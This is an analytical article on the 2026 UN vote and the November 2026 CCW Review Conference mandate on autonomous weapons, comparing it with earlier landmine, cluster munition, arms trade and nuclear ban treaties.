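Not all of the 76 are among the 98. Automated Decision Research points out that some of the 76 have never explicitly supported a binding instrument. In September, Brazil delivered a statement for 47 states calling for negotiations on "an instrument". Excélsior described this statement and one by Algeria for the African countries as a call for binding rules. That description fits the African Group, which had supported a binding instrument in March, but it goes beyond what Brazil's group said.

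The campaign also keeps a running total of states that have ever expressed general support for a binding instrument, which stood at 130 in September. The count of 98 two months later most likely covers only the states that took this position at the conference, alone or in a group, since the headline refers to the conference. It would leave out governments that stayed away or did not speak, so the lower figure does not mean that 32 governments changed their minds. The figures of 76, 98 and 130 all come from one campaign with an interest in high numbers, although it has published the list and method behind the 76.

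Even on the most generous count, at least 33 of the 163 yes-voters had not publicly supported a binding instrument by September, and at least 87 had not offered to negotiate on the elements text. The second figure is higher partly for reasons other than disagreement with the text. At least 29 of the 87 are outside the CCW and had little reason to comment on a draft by its experts. Many small governments vote in New York but rarely send anyone to the Geneva talks. By the last morning of the September session, only 53 states had spoken there in their own name.

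### Doubts among the yes-voters

Some governments that vote yes have reservations about a treaty. No published roll call names the 163, but the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea were probably among them. None voted against the resolution, and none had voted against or abstained on the previous one when the plenary adopted it in 2025. A week after the experts finished, all five spoke about what should come next, and their positions clearly differed, according to the United Nations transcript.

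France was the most open to negotiations. Its delegate said the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that France would accept another mandate if others could not agree. On 22 October, France also joined a statement by 50 countries that called it "urgent" to establish human control over the use of force, according to Excélsior. Neither position commits France to a binding text.

Germany regretted that the report lacked some elements and wanted work on a "meaningful instrument", but did not say what legal form the instrument should take. Germany, Belgium, France and Singapore had earlier written a paper that set out options for the next step, without insisting on a treaty.

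The United Kingdom asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the September consensus. This suggests a cautious mandate, since Russia and the United States were part of that consensus. In 2025 the United Kingdom spoke for the 15 countries that did not want negotiations to prejudge their outcome. It neither requested nor ruled out a treaty in these statements.

Japan and South Korea both care more about whether the major powers join than about how strict the rules are, perhaps because both are close American allies with heavily armed neighbours. Japan hopes to develop rules that can win consensus within the CCW. South Korea warned that separate efforts elsewhere would weaken the work, and it wanted future discussions to continue in the experts' group.

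Türkiye is the only one of the larger states with doubts about a treaty to have rejected one outright. On 4 September its delegate said that the experts' work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument or form the basis for one. Türkiye also makes the Kargu-2, the loitering munition in the UN report on Libya. The country may well have abstained in October 2026, so it is a poor example of a state that voted yes but prefers a non-binding text.

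These six governments therefore do not appear to be a bloc. Türkiye opposes a treaty, France is willing to negotiate, and the other four have left the question open. Automated Decision Research found a similar spread among the 26 countries that spoke most often at the experts' meeting in March. Thirteen supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

Singapore gave the clearest argument for waiting. Its delegate accepted that many consider a binding instrument the "gold standard", but said a premature one would not deserve that name if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. India wanted more time for deliberation and an exchange of national practices. Switzerland wants a legally binding instrument within the CCW but would accept a package with some binding parts and others that are only political commitments.

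Supporters of a treaty also disagree about where to negotiate it. South Africa wants a clear mandate to negotiate but has cautioned against moving the subject out of the CCW. Stop Killer Robots considers the forum less important than getting started, and says willing states should go ahead even if others refuse to join.

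## What force does such a resolution have, and have earlier ones led to treaties?

The vote of 29 October does not oblige any government to stop building autonomous weapons, or even to join negotiations. Under Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly may discuss almost any international question and make recommendations to states. Article 11 mentions "disarmament and the regulation of armaments", but the Assembly can only make recommendations on those too. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto them.

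The Assembly has more power over the UN's own work. It approves the budget and divides the cost among the members, who have to pay. It can set up new bodies and order studies to encourage the development of international law. It used such powers when it asked Guterres for a report in 2023 and arranged two days of talks in New York a year later. Russia voted against both resolutions but still had to pay its share of the UN's regular budget.

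The Assembly can also convene a conference to write a treaty. Chapter IV does not mention such conferences, but the Assembly has called them for decades. One of them produced the CCW, the forum now defended by states that do not want the Assembly to handle autonomous weapons. That conference met in Geneva in 1979 and 1980 under two Assembly resolutions, according to the treaty's official record, the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*.

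The ICRC and AFP describe the 2026 resolution as a recommendation that does not convene a conference. The plenary needs a two-thirds majority for recommendations on international peace and security. In the committee, 163 of the 168 yes and no votes were in favor. If the plenary applied the two-thirds rule to the same votes, 112 would be enough.

### Could the vote help to create customary law?

States also have obligations under customary international law that no treaty contains. Its rules grow out of what states do, provided they do it because they believe the law requires or allows it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out how to recognise such a rule in conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018). There must be a general practice that is widespread, representative and consistent, and that practice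 must be accepted as law (lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*). A resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it can be evidence of what states believe the law is, or help a rule to develop.

A vote for negotiations is weak evidence that a government believes a rule already exists. It shows that the government wants a rule, and may even suggest that it believes there isn't one yet. The International Court of Justice (1996) reasoned in a similar way in its opinion on nuclear weapons, when it considered a 1961 Assembly resolution that declared their use illegal. The Assembly had based this on general principles of the law of war, and the court inferred that it knew of no specific ban, because it could otherwise have cited one.

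The court also found that several of the Assembly's resolutions against nuclear weapons fell short of proving a shared belief that using the weapons was illegal, because they had passed with many no votes and abstentions. The 1961 resolution, for example, passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. The 2026 vote, at 163 to 5, showed much broader support. But the court also found that no customary ban could emerge while a number of states still relied on nuclear deterrence, even though large majorities had asked every year for a convention against the use of nuclear weapons. That obstacle is harder for supporters of new rules to overcome, because armies that are developing and testing self-targeting drones could prevent a customary ban on them in the same way.

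The votes of some states weigh more than others. The International Law Commission says in its commentary that an assessment of state practice must consider "specially affected States", those most involved in the activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. It adds that the term does not refer to how powerful a state is. The American and Russian votes therefore matter because both countries develop autonomous weapons. For a rule on foreign investment, the commission would look at the countries that receive the money as well as those that send it. By the same logic, countries whose soldiers and civilians are likely to be attacked by autonomous weapons are specially affected too. Ukraine would qualify both as a developer and as a likely target. Even so, it is hard to see how a practice could count as general if most of the weapons' developers rejected it.

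If a customary ban emerged, a state that had clearly and persistently objected to it as it formed would be exempt. Russia, which has opposed all four resolutions, would be the most likely to claim this exemption. Its votes alone might not be enough, because opposing negotiations is not the same as objecting to a particular rule.

None of this affects the basic rules that the Assembly has repeated in its resolutions, such as the ban on attacking civilians. The court held that the fundamental rules of humanitarian law bind every state, whether or not that state has joined the treaties that contain them. Those rules would apply to autonomous weapons even if the Assembly had never voted on the subject.

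### Four treaties

The vote is more likely to matter as a step towards a treaty. Since 1997, states have concluded four major weapons treaties after talks that required consensus failed or produced less than most governments wanted. The table gives the most relevant Assembly vote before each treaty, as votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Treaty | Assembly vote | Negotiated in | Parties | Some states outside |
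|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | 155–0–10 (1996) | A process outside the UN | 162 | China, India, Russia, United States |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | None | A process outside the UN | About 110 | China, India, Russia, United States |
| Arms trade (2013) | 151–1–20 (2009) | UN conferences | More than 110 | India, Russia, United States |
| Nuclear weapons (2017) | 113–35–13 (2016) | A UN conference | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

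### Landmines

The landmine treaty is the closest parallel, because it too began with disappointment in the CCW. In May 1996 the convention's parties amended their protocol on mines to regulate anti-personnel mines in more detail, but they did not ban them. When the Holy See joined the convention in 1997, it called the changes "insufficient and inadequate".

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines before the end of 1997. On 10 December 1996 the General Assembly voted 155 to none, with 10 abstentions (some counts give 156 in favour), to urge states to "pursue vigorously" a binding agreement to ban the mines. The resolution did not specify whether states should negotiate through Canada's process or in another forum. Negotiators finished the treaty in Oslo in September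 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if they could not reach consensus, and 122 states signed it that December.

The 1996 resolution did not start the Ottawa process, though it showed that no government was willing to vote against a ban on anti-personnel mines. The vote was also a poor guide to which states would join the treaty. The United States led the resolution's sponsors, but then tried to move the negotiations to the Conference on Disarmament, failed to win an exception for mines in Korea, and never joined. Of the ten states that abstained, only Belarus and Türkiye later joined. The other eight, including Russia and China, are still among the 35 countries outside the treaty. AFP's report on the French site Boursorama, *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, also lists India, Israel and Syria among the countries outside it.

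For about twenty years the treaty worked better than its critics had expected. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines, but Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts only 15 non-members that still make them or keep the option to do so. Five of those appear to be actively producing or developing them.

The recorded number of people killed or injured each year by land mines and other explosives left behind by war had fallen to around 3,500 by 2013, but it was at least 6,929 in 2025. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, accounted for just over half of the 2025 total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

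The Mine Ban Treaty has also begun to lose members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania submitted their withdrawals on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, each to take effect six months later, according to Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Poland wants almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, as The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports.

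Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing country is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it would instead "suspend" the treaty, which Human Rights Watch considers unlawful. It has since made and used new mines, some of them 3D-printed and dropped by drones. Meanwhile, Tonga and the Marshall Islands joined the treaty in 2025, and Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict.

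### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area, and many do not explode until someone touches them later. In November 2006 the CCW's Review Conference could not agree to negotiate a ban on them. Norway announced that it would host talks for any government that wanted a ban, and the talks opened in Oslo in February 2007. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty banning the weapons in Dublin, and 94 signed it in Oslo that December.

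The General Assembly had not called for the Convention on Cluster Munitions before states signed it in 2008. It passed its first substantive resolution supporting the convention in 2015, by 139 votes to 2, with 40 abstentions. A treaty therefore does not require a large Assembly vote if enough governments are willing to negotiate without one.

The CCW also kept working on cluster munitions. By 2011 the United States had backed a draft protocol that would have banned only older ones. Around 50 countries, many of them members of the Oslo treaty, rejected it because they feared a weaker agreement would make the remaining weapons look acceptable. The consensus rule normally protects the large military powers, but here it let supporters of a stricter treaty block a weak one. Supporters of a strict treaty on autonomous weapons could block a weak protocol in the same way.

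The members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed their declared stockpiles, which contained nearly 180 million bomblets. Russia, Ukraine and the United States are not members. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions heavily since 2022, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to withdraw.

### The arms trade

The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to refuse exports of conventional arms when they know the buyer would use them for genocide or war crimes, and to assess the risk of other serious abuses. It does not ban any weapon. It took longer than the other three treaties, and the Assembly played a larger part in creating it.

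In 2006 the Assembly voted 153 to 1, with 24 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General for states' views on an arms trade treaty. The United States cast the only vote against, but changed its position in 2009, when the sponsors agreed that the negotiating conference would work by consensus. The Assembly then scheduled the conference for 2012. Under that rule, the conference ended without a treaty after the United States asked for more time and others, including Russia, did the same. A second conference failed in March 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text.

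The Assembly had set up the conference, so the supporters could take the same text to the plenary, which adopted it on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The process took a little over six years, from the request for views to adoption. The sponsors of the autonomous weapons resolutions started with a similar request in 2023 and are now in their fourth year.

China abstained in the 2013 vote on the Arms Trade Treaty but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed it, then announced in 2019 that it would not ratify, and Russia and India have never signed. Members have continued to sell weapons to countries at war, and they judge the risks themselves, so the treaty's effect on the trade is difficult to measure. In 2024, though, a Dutch appeal court relied partly on the treaty when it ordered the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter jets to Israel. The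 Supreme Court lifted that order in 2025 but told the government to reassess the export licence.

### Nuclear weapons

In December 2016 the Assembly decided to convene a conference on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The vote was 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, far closer than any on autonomous weapons. The conference followed the Assembly's rules, so no state could block it. It opened in March 2017 and adopted the treaty on 7 July by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention.

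None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in negotiating the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and almost all of their allies stayed away. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, cast the only vote against it. The treaty has been in force since January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of it. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, and the treaty's members have begun to discuss help for people harmed by nuclear tests.

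### The size of the vote explains little

The ban on nuclear weapons had the smallest majority of the four and went from vote to treaty in less than seven months. The cluster munitions treaty was negotiated without such a vote. Because all four efforts produced treaties, they don't show how often a large vote fails to produce one. In 1993 the Assembly called without objection for a treaty to end the production of uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. It left the negotiations to the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus and still has not produced a text.

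In all four cases, the negotiations were set up so that no single state could block them permanently. Canada and Norway organised their own talks. In 2016 the Assembly fixed a year, a place and a voting rule. The arms trade negotiators had accepted a consensus rule, but they could go back to the Assembly when consensus failed. The 2026 resolution does not seem to set up such negotiations, so it resembles the 1996 landmine resolution, but without an invitation to negotiate like the one Canada issued.

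Such a resolution can still be useful. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who helped start the Assembly's work on autonomous weapons, was also one of the architects of the nuclear ban. Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, told Asian governments in April that the Assembly's resolutions "democratize" the discussion and express what the wider world expects of the talks in Geneva. He said a strong call from the Assembly could "provide the impetus needed" for the next phase. The landmine vote lends this some support, because a government considering hosting talks in 1997 knew that most of the world was at least willing to say it wanted a ban.

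### A protocol to the CCW

The most direct route to a treaty is a new protocol to the CCW, which most governments say they prefer. The parties would normally agree on a mandate by consensus, so any of them could block it. SIPRI has linked the deadlock in many CCW discussions partly to states exploiting this rule.

Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) offers a way around a refusal. Any party can propose a protocol on a new category of weapon, and the Secretary-General then asks all the parties whether to hold a conference on it. If a majority agrees, he must convene one promptly. Stop Killer Robots pointed out in August that 65 of the 128 parties would be enough. Human Rights Watch counts 70 parties in favour of negotiations, although some of them may want to negotiate only if Russia and the United States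 agree.

Adopting a protocol at the end of such a conference would be the harder problem. Under Article 8, states would adopt it "in the same manner as this Convention", and they adopted the convention by consensus. Supporters could argue that the article does not mention consensus, but objectors would have a good case that consensus is required. All states could take part fully, including those outside the CCW, such as North Korea and Iran.

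If the negotiators succeeded, the protocol would take effect six months after 20 states had accepted it. No party to the CCW has to accept a new protocol. The United States joined the convention in 1995 but did not accept its protocol on incendiary weapons until 2009. The consensus rule therefore gives the United States and Russia control over the wording of rules they could still reject. Supporters would be making concessions to keep both countries in the talks, with no assurance that either would accept the protocol.

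### A conference called by the Assembly

The 163 states could instead pass another resolution that convenes a negotiating conference. All 193 UN members could take part, and the conference could cover policing and human rights as well as war. The UN would pay for a secretariat and interpreters from its regular budget, which matters to governments that cannot afford their own diplomatic campaign.

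The sponsors would have to choose between the two models. A consensus rule, as in the arms trade talks, might bring in the United States, and the Assembly could still adopt the text by vote if the conference failed, but this would probably take years. Majority voting, as in the nuclear talks, could produce a treaty quickly but would lose the sponsors many of their present supporters. India and the 15 countries in the British-led group all want the subject to stay in the CCW. The vote on such a resolution would show how many states are ready to negotiate without the major powers, which can't be inferred from the 163 votes for "an instrument".

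### A treaty outside the UN

One government or a small group could also invite other states to negotiate, as Canada and Norway did. The organisers can set the aim in advance and admit only states that share it, so they don't spend the first year arguing about the mandate. Canada's process took 14 months from invitation to signature, and Norway's took 25.

Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to go outside the CCW if it stays blocked. He thinks whether an "Oslo Process" for autonomous weapons happens depends on what the CCW does in 2027 and 2028 and on whether the pro-treaty majority has the political will to act.

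Those governments have reasons to wait. Canada and Norway could draw on years of field evidence from surgeons and deminers. Nobody has comparable evidence for autonomous weapons, because so few attacks have been confirmed. An independent process would also lose the September text's main advantage, which is that Russia, China and the United States have accepted it. Negotiators could copy its wording, but those three governments would not regard the result as the text they had agreed to.

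### Is a treaty worth having without the major powers?

The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from the war in Ukraine. Russia never joined the landmine treaty and has used mines there on a scale not seen for decades. The treaty did restrain Russia's neighbours, until five of them decided that it was no longer safe to be bound by it. Ukraine broke it while still a member. Sceptics argue that a treaty without the main military powers disarms the states that were already the least dangerous.

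Supporters reply that a treaty also influences countries that never join, because it makes a weapon disreputable, and an army that uses it loses support among its allies, public and suppliers. The usual example is the United States, which banned exports of anti-personnel mines for 32 years before it sent some to Ukraine in 2024, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*. In 2016 the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, Textron, stopped making them and said that the political climate had made it hard to get foreign sales approved.

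The American export ban is a weaker example than it looks, because it dates from 1992, five years before the landmine treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it. The campaign against mines may have helped to start the ban and keep it in place, but the ban ended when a friendly country was fighting for its survival. The Trump administration lifted earlier limits on American use of mines in 2025. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* reports that researchers have found signs that US forces may have scattered anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban, in Iran in March 2026. Stigma seems to influence countries outside a treaty more in peacetime and minor wars than when they think a great deal is at stake.

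Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to stigmatise than landmines. Anyone can recognise a mine, and a child who has lost a leg to one shows the harm it does. After a drone strike, investigators may need the drone's computer to find out whether a person or a program chose the target. Armies could also abandon a treaty on autonomous weapons much faster. Finland will need about two years after leaving the landmine treaty to start producing mines, whereas a country with homing drones might only need new software to make them select their own targets.

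A treaty without the major powers could, in one respect, achieve more against autonomous weapons than one did against nuclear weapons. Kmentt stressed that only a few countries are developing autonomous weapons, but that manufacturers will sell them cheaply and they will spread easily. Most governments will encounter them as buyers or targets. If a hundred countries agreed not to buy, host or pass on autonomous weapons that target people, manufacturers would lose part of their market, and police forces and smaller armies in those countries would be less likely to acquire them. The landmine treaty nearly ended the legal trade in mines, even though the largest powers did not join.

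Such a treaty would do little for soldiers and civilians near the front in Ukraine. Autonomous weapons still work when the enemy jams their radio links, and neither side would give them up just because countries far from the war had banned them.

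## What came of the call at the Geneva conference in November 2026?

On 21 November 2026 the CCW's parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. They did not call this work a negotiation, and they put off deciding whether the result should be binding. Their Seventh Review Conference had opened in Geneva on 16 November and was due to end on the 20th.

The parties had a practical reason to agree on at least a new mandate for the Group of Governmental Experts, because the existing one ran out in 2026 and the CCW would otherwise have had no body working on autonomous weapons. The group had left them its elements text as a possible starting point.

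### One year or five?

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the strongest mandate. They wanted the conference to open formal negotiations on a binding instrument that would prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. They also wanted states to adopt it as a CCW protocol within a year, according to *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. Campaigners had asked for the same timetable four days before the conference, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument.

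A year would have been very fast. According to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which recounts *The Guardian*'s reporting, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months. Canada's landmine process took 14 months, among governments that had chosen to negotiate a ban. The seven states would have needed the consent of all 128 parties, several of which did not want a treaty.

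The United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Agenda on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a summary of AFP's coverage. The process would have run until about 2031, when the next Review Conference is due. The extra time might have helped states with the technical questions they left open in September, such as when to review a weapon again after a software update, but armies would probably have fielded many self-targeting weapons by then. The American delegation said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at that week's summit of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC.

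France sought a compromise combining binding and non-binding measures, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Switzerland had said in September that it could accept such a package.

Some other governments' positions are less clear. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which also relies on *The Guardian*, lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, France and Germany among the states that opposed a new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. It also reports that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, although four of the six listed opponents are in NATO. A government could fit both descriptions if it would accept a protocol eventually but didn't want to commit itself in November, and France's proposal is consistent with that position. The report also counts China and Iran among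 the states that supported or were open to a protocol, although both had abstained in New York.

### Russia objects to the observers

The conference first had to adopt an agenda, which also required consensus. On the opening morning, Russia objected to letting observers, including campaign groups and the European Union, take part in the debate. All 27 EU members are parties to the convention and could still speak for themselves, but the EU usually also delivers joint statements on their behalf.

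Proceedings stopped before noon, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, ordered informal consultations but was still looking for a solution six hours later. Russia's representative assured him of his country's "full, positive and constructive support".

Russia justified its objection by accusing the EU of "irresponsible behaviour", according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Rússia atrapalha negociação na ONU para regular armas autônomas*. Tariq Rauf, the former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen that many delegations now see the EU as "disruptive" and "hypocritical" because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine but says little about Gaza or the attacks on Iran. He was giving a personal view and did not name the delegations. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted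 to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons. Excluding observers could have spared it some of that criticism, but Ukraine, as a party to the convention, could still raise the subject.

CCW meetings had run into this kind of trouble before. Reaching Critical Will (2025) noted that some states had prevented substantial debate at past meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure or by blocking participation, and that few delegations seemed willing to chair the Review Conference. The Eastern European states gave up their right to nominate a president, which then passed to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Switzerland, which belongs to neither group, eventually took the presidency.

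States never resolved the dispute over observers. According to Rauf, the conference ended without formally adopting its agenda or its rules of procedure. States met informally all week, mostly behind closed doors. They could still take a decision at the end if no party objected.

The closed meetings also kept out some governments that had not joined the convention. *The Guardian* reported that on the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president over the exclusion of several such states. Some of the excluded governments had probably voted in October for the negotiations the conference was discussing.

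The parties also failed to review the convention, which is the main purpose of a Review Conference. They were supposed to examine how well states were following its existing rules, including those on mines and incendiary weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, found it very unfortunate that procedural difficulties had prevented any review, according to the Turkish news report *Kızılhaç, ülkelere otonom silahlar için yasal bağlayıcı belge çağrısını yineledi* (2026). She was particularly concerned because conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing. The parties can discuss these matters at their annual meetings, but the next full review is about five years away.

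### The last two days

Russia continued to slow the talks after states had a draft report to discuss. On Thursday it repeatedly demanded changes to the draft, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. On Friday it raised more objections and proposed more amendments, according to a Reuters report in Világgazdaság, *Megállapodtak a „gyilkos robotokról” szóló ENSZ-tárgyalások folytatásáról* (2026). Diplomats told *The Guardian* that the Russian delegation was deliberately stalling and not acting in good faith, while the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept.

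That night the delegates had to move from the main assembly hall to a smaller room upstairs, because technicians needed the hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship match. Before midnight a crowd of them huddled around Russia's representative for a long time, and later 15 delegates talked quietly on a staircase, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

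AFP saw a draft from these talks that was much stronger than the final mandate in one respect, because it proposed negotiations on a binding "framework protocol". But the protocol's contents would have been modest, essentially codifying the humanitarian law that already applies to autonomous weapons and exploring ways to implement it. Negotiators could have developed further rules only "where appropriate".

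Even this draft did not satisfy everyone who wanted a treaty. Magnus Lovold of the philanthropic fund Lex International warned that it looked designed to keep the talks stuck in the CCW's consensus process for years. He had a point, because governments could have used a protocol that mostly repeated existing law to say that the problem was solved.

One diplomat told AFP anonymously that states were very close to agreeing to "negotiate something" and that only one delegation was actively opposing it. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Thöni later said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

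Thöni's use of the plural supports Meyer. The United States had voted against the 2025 resolution partly because it mentioned "future negotiations", so it had reason to welcome the change even if it did not push for it. Russia clearly obstructed the most, but it was probably not the only state that wanted a weaker mandate.

The parties finally adopted the mandate between four and five o'clock on Saturday morning.

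### What does the mandate ask for?

The mandate's central phrase, as Rauf quotes it, directs states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The table compares the mandate with the ICRC's and AFP's descriptions of the October resolution.

| | October resolution | Geneva mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate | "Elaborate, by consensus" |
| Product | An instrument | "An instrument" |
| Period | No known deadline | 2027–2028 |
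| Legal status | Apparently open | Experts to make a recommendation |

In diplomatic language, to "elaborate" an instrument means to draft it. In 2019, for example, the General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the finished treaty in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) says that countries agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord, which uses the word in its everyday sense of saying more about something. Yeni Şafak's English version says that states agreed to "develop" a pact, which is closer to what diplomats mean.

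The experts can therefore write a complete text under this mandate, but a government can help draft it without conceding that it is negotiating a treaty. A government that dislikes the result can argue that the text is only preparatory and that negotiations would need another decision. The October resolution called for negotiations, so the mandate meets that request in substance only if the parties treat the drafting as a negotiation.

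The CCW had used the verb "elaborate" before, so it is also less of a breakthrough than it may seem. According to Stop Killer Robots, the 2021 Review Conference told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The previous mandate, which United Nations (2025) reproduces, asked them to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". Now they are to elaborate the instrument itself, which on paper is the most concrete task the group has had.

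The First Committee could approve its call over five objections, but the instrument requires consensus, so a single objection would be enough to stop it. Objectors can also demand cuts, as they did with the elements text.

**"An instrument".** The mandate matches the October request most closely here. In both texts the word leaves the legal form open.

Rauf says that the parties dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate at Russia's insistence. The words would have fit a CCW mandate, since the treaty's full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Without them, a government can more easily argue for an instrument that only lists good practices or restates existing law.

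The deletion doesn't stop the experts from proposing bans. Thöni told reporters that the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate, in line with the two-tier approach, but his interpretation does not bind the parties. It is also unclear whether the October resolution asked for prohibitions and restrictions, but the mandate falls short of the binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" that Guterres had requested in his opening video message.

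The two-year period, 2027–2028, is closer to the one year that the seven states wanted than to the five that Washington proposed. It also doesn't conflict with the October resolution, which seems to have set no date. But it leaves little time for formal meetings if the group keeps its old schedule. The 2023 mandate gave it ten days a year, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). At that rate, the group would have 20 days for an entire instrument, after taking 30 for the elements.

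The experts are also to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to A News. The parties would then have to decide. Both steps would normally require consensus, so opponents of a treaty will have at least two chances to block one, even if they accept the text.

Deciding the form later also makes drafting harder, because a government may accept a broad commitment in a declaration but reject the same wording in a treaty. The September dispute over the word "shall" is likely to return.

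### An achievement or a missed opportunity?

Nakamitsu and Thöni both called the outcome a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for more, and said the outcome could be viewed positively or negatively. She considered the path to a binding instrument "still open". Thöni argued that the agreement showed diplomacy could still produce results in a deeply divided world.

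Thöni, who had chaired the conference, and Nakamitsu, who leads the UN's disarmament work, both had an interest in presenting it as a success. Still, the parties could easily have left without any mandate. They had failed to agree even on an agenda, and Meyer had warned on the last night that they could not leave "with empty hands".

The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. It wrote that "an opportunity has been missed", but saw the overwhelming number of states in favour of negotiations as a strong signal. ICRC official Cordula Droege warned afterwards that it would be much harder to "put the genie back in the bottle" if governments left the weapons unregulated, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

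Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Verity Coyle, deputy director for arms at Human Rights Watch, said the agreement did not establish the steps needed to adopt new rules while the technology advanced. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, accused states of "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

That criticism is fair about the legal question, which the parties postponed, but less fair about the drafting, because the experts now have to produce an instrument and not just more elements of one. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that a diplomat from a country that wants new law called the outcome disappointing but said it could have been much worse, which is perhaps the most balanced verdict.

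Supporters of a treaty disagree about whether having no mandate would have been worse than two more years of talks. Failure to agree on one would have ended the experts' work, at least for a time, and might have wasted the consensus on the elements text. But it would also have removed the main argument for waiting. If Lovold is right about the CCW, the talks will mainly delay governments that might otherwise negotiate a treaty elsewhere.

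### Why did the headlines disagree?

Some reports of a collapse came out before the conference ended. A Head Topics article with "Geneva Talks Collapse" in its headline describes a deadlock on Friday afternoon, more than twelve hours before the parties agreed on the mandate.

Others judged the outcome by whether states had agreed to a treaty or a ban. *UN conference fails to agree on ban on "killer robots"*, a 1news.az article that draws on the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, has a headline that is correct in that sense but could mislead readers into thinking that states had voted on a ban and rejected it. According to the article, states were discussing only whether to negotiate, and in what framework. In Deen's headline, the UN's attempt hit a "dead end", although his article also describes the two-year process.

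Yeni Şafak and Világgazdaság instead put the agreement to continue in their headlines. Коммерсантъ wrote that states had put the question off until 2028, which is true of the treaty decision but leaves out the drafting due before then.

The news reports differ most confusingly on whether countries agreed to negotiate. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to open formal negotiations, while Khaama Press reports that they failed to do so. ABC Color apparently treats drafting an instrument as negotiating it, which is reasonable in practice. Khaama Press is closer to the formal decision, because some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate".

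### What happens next?

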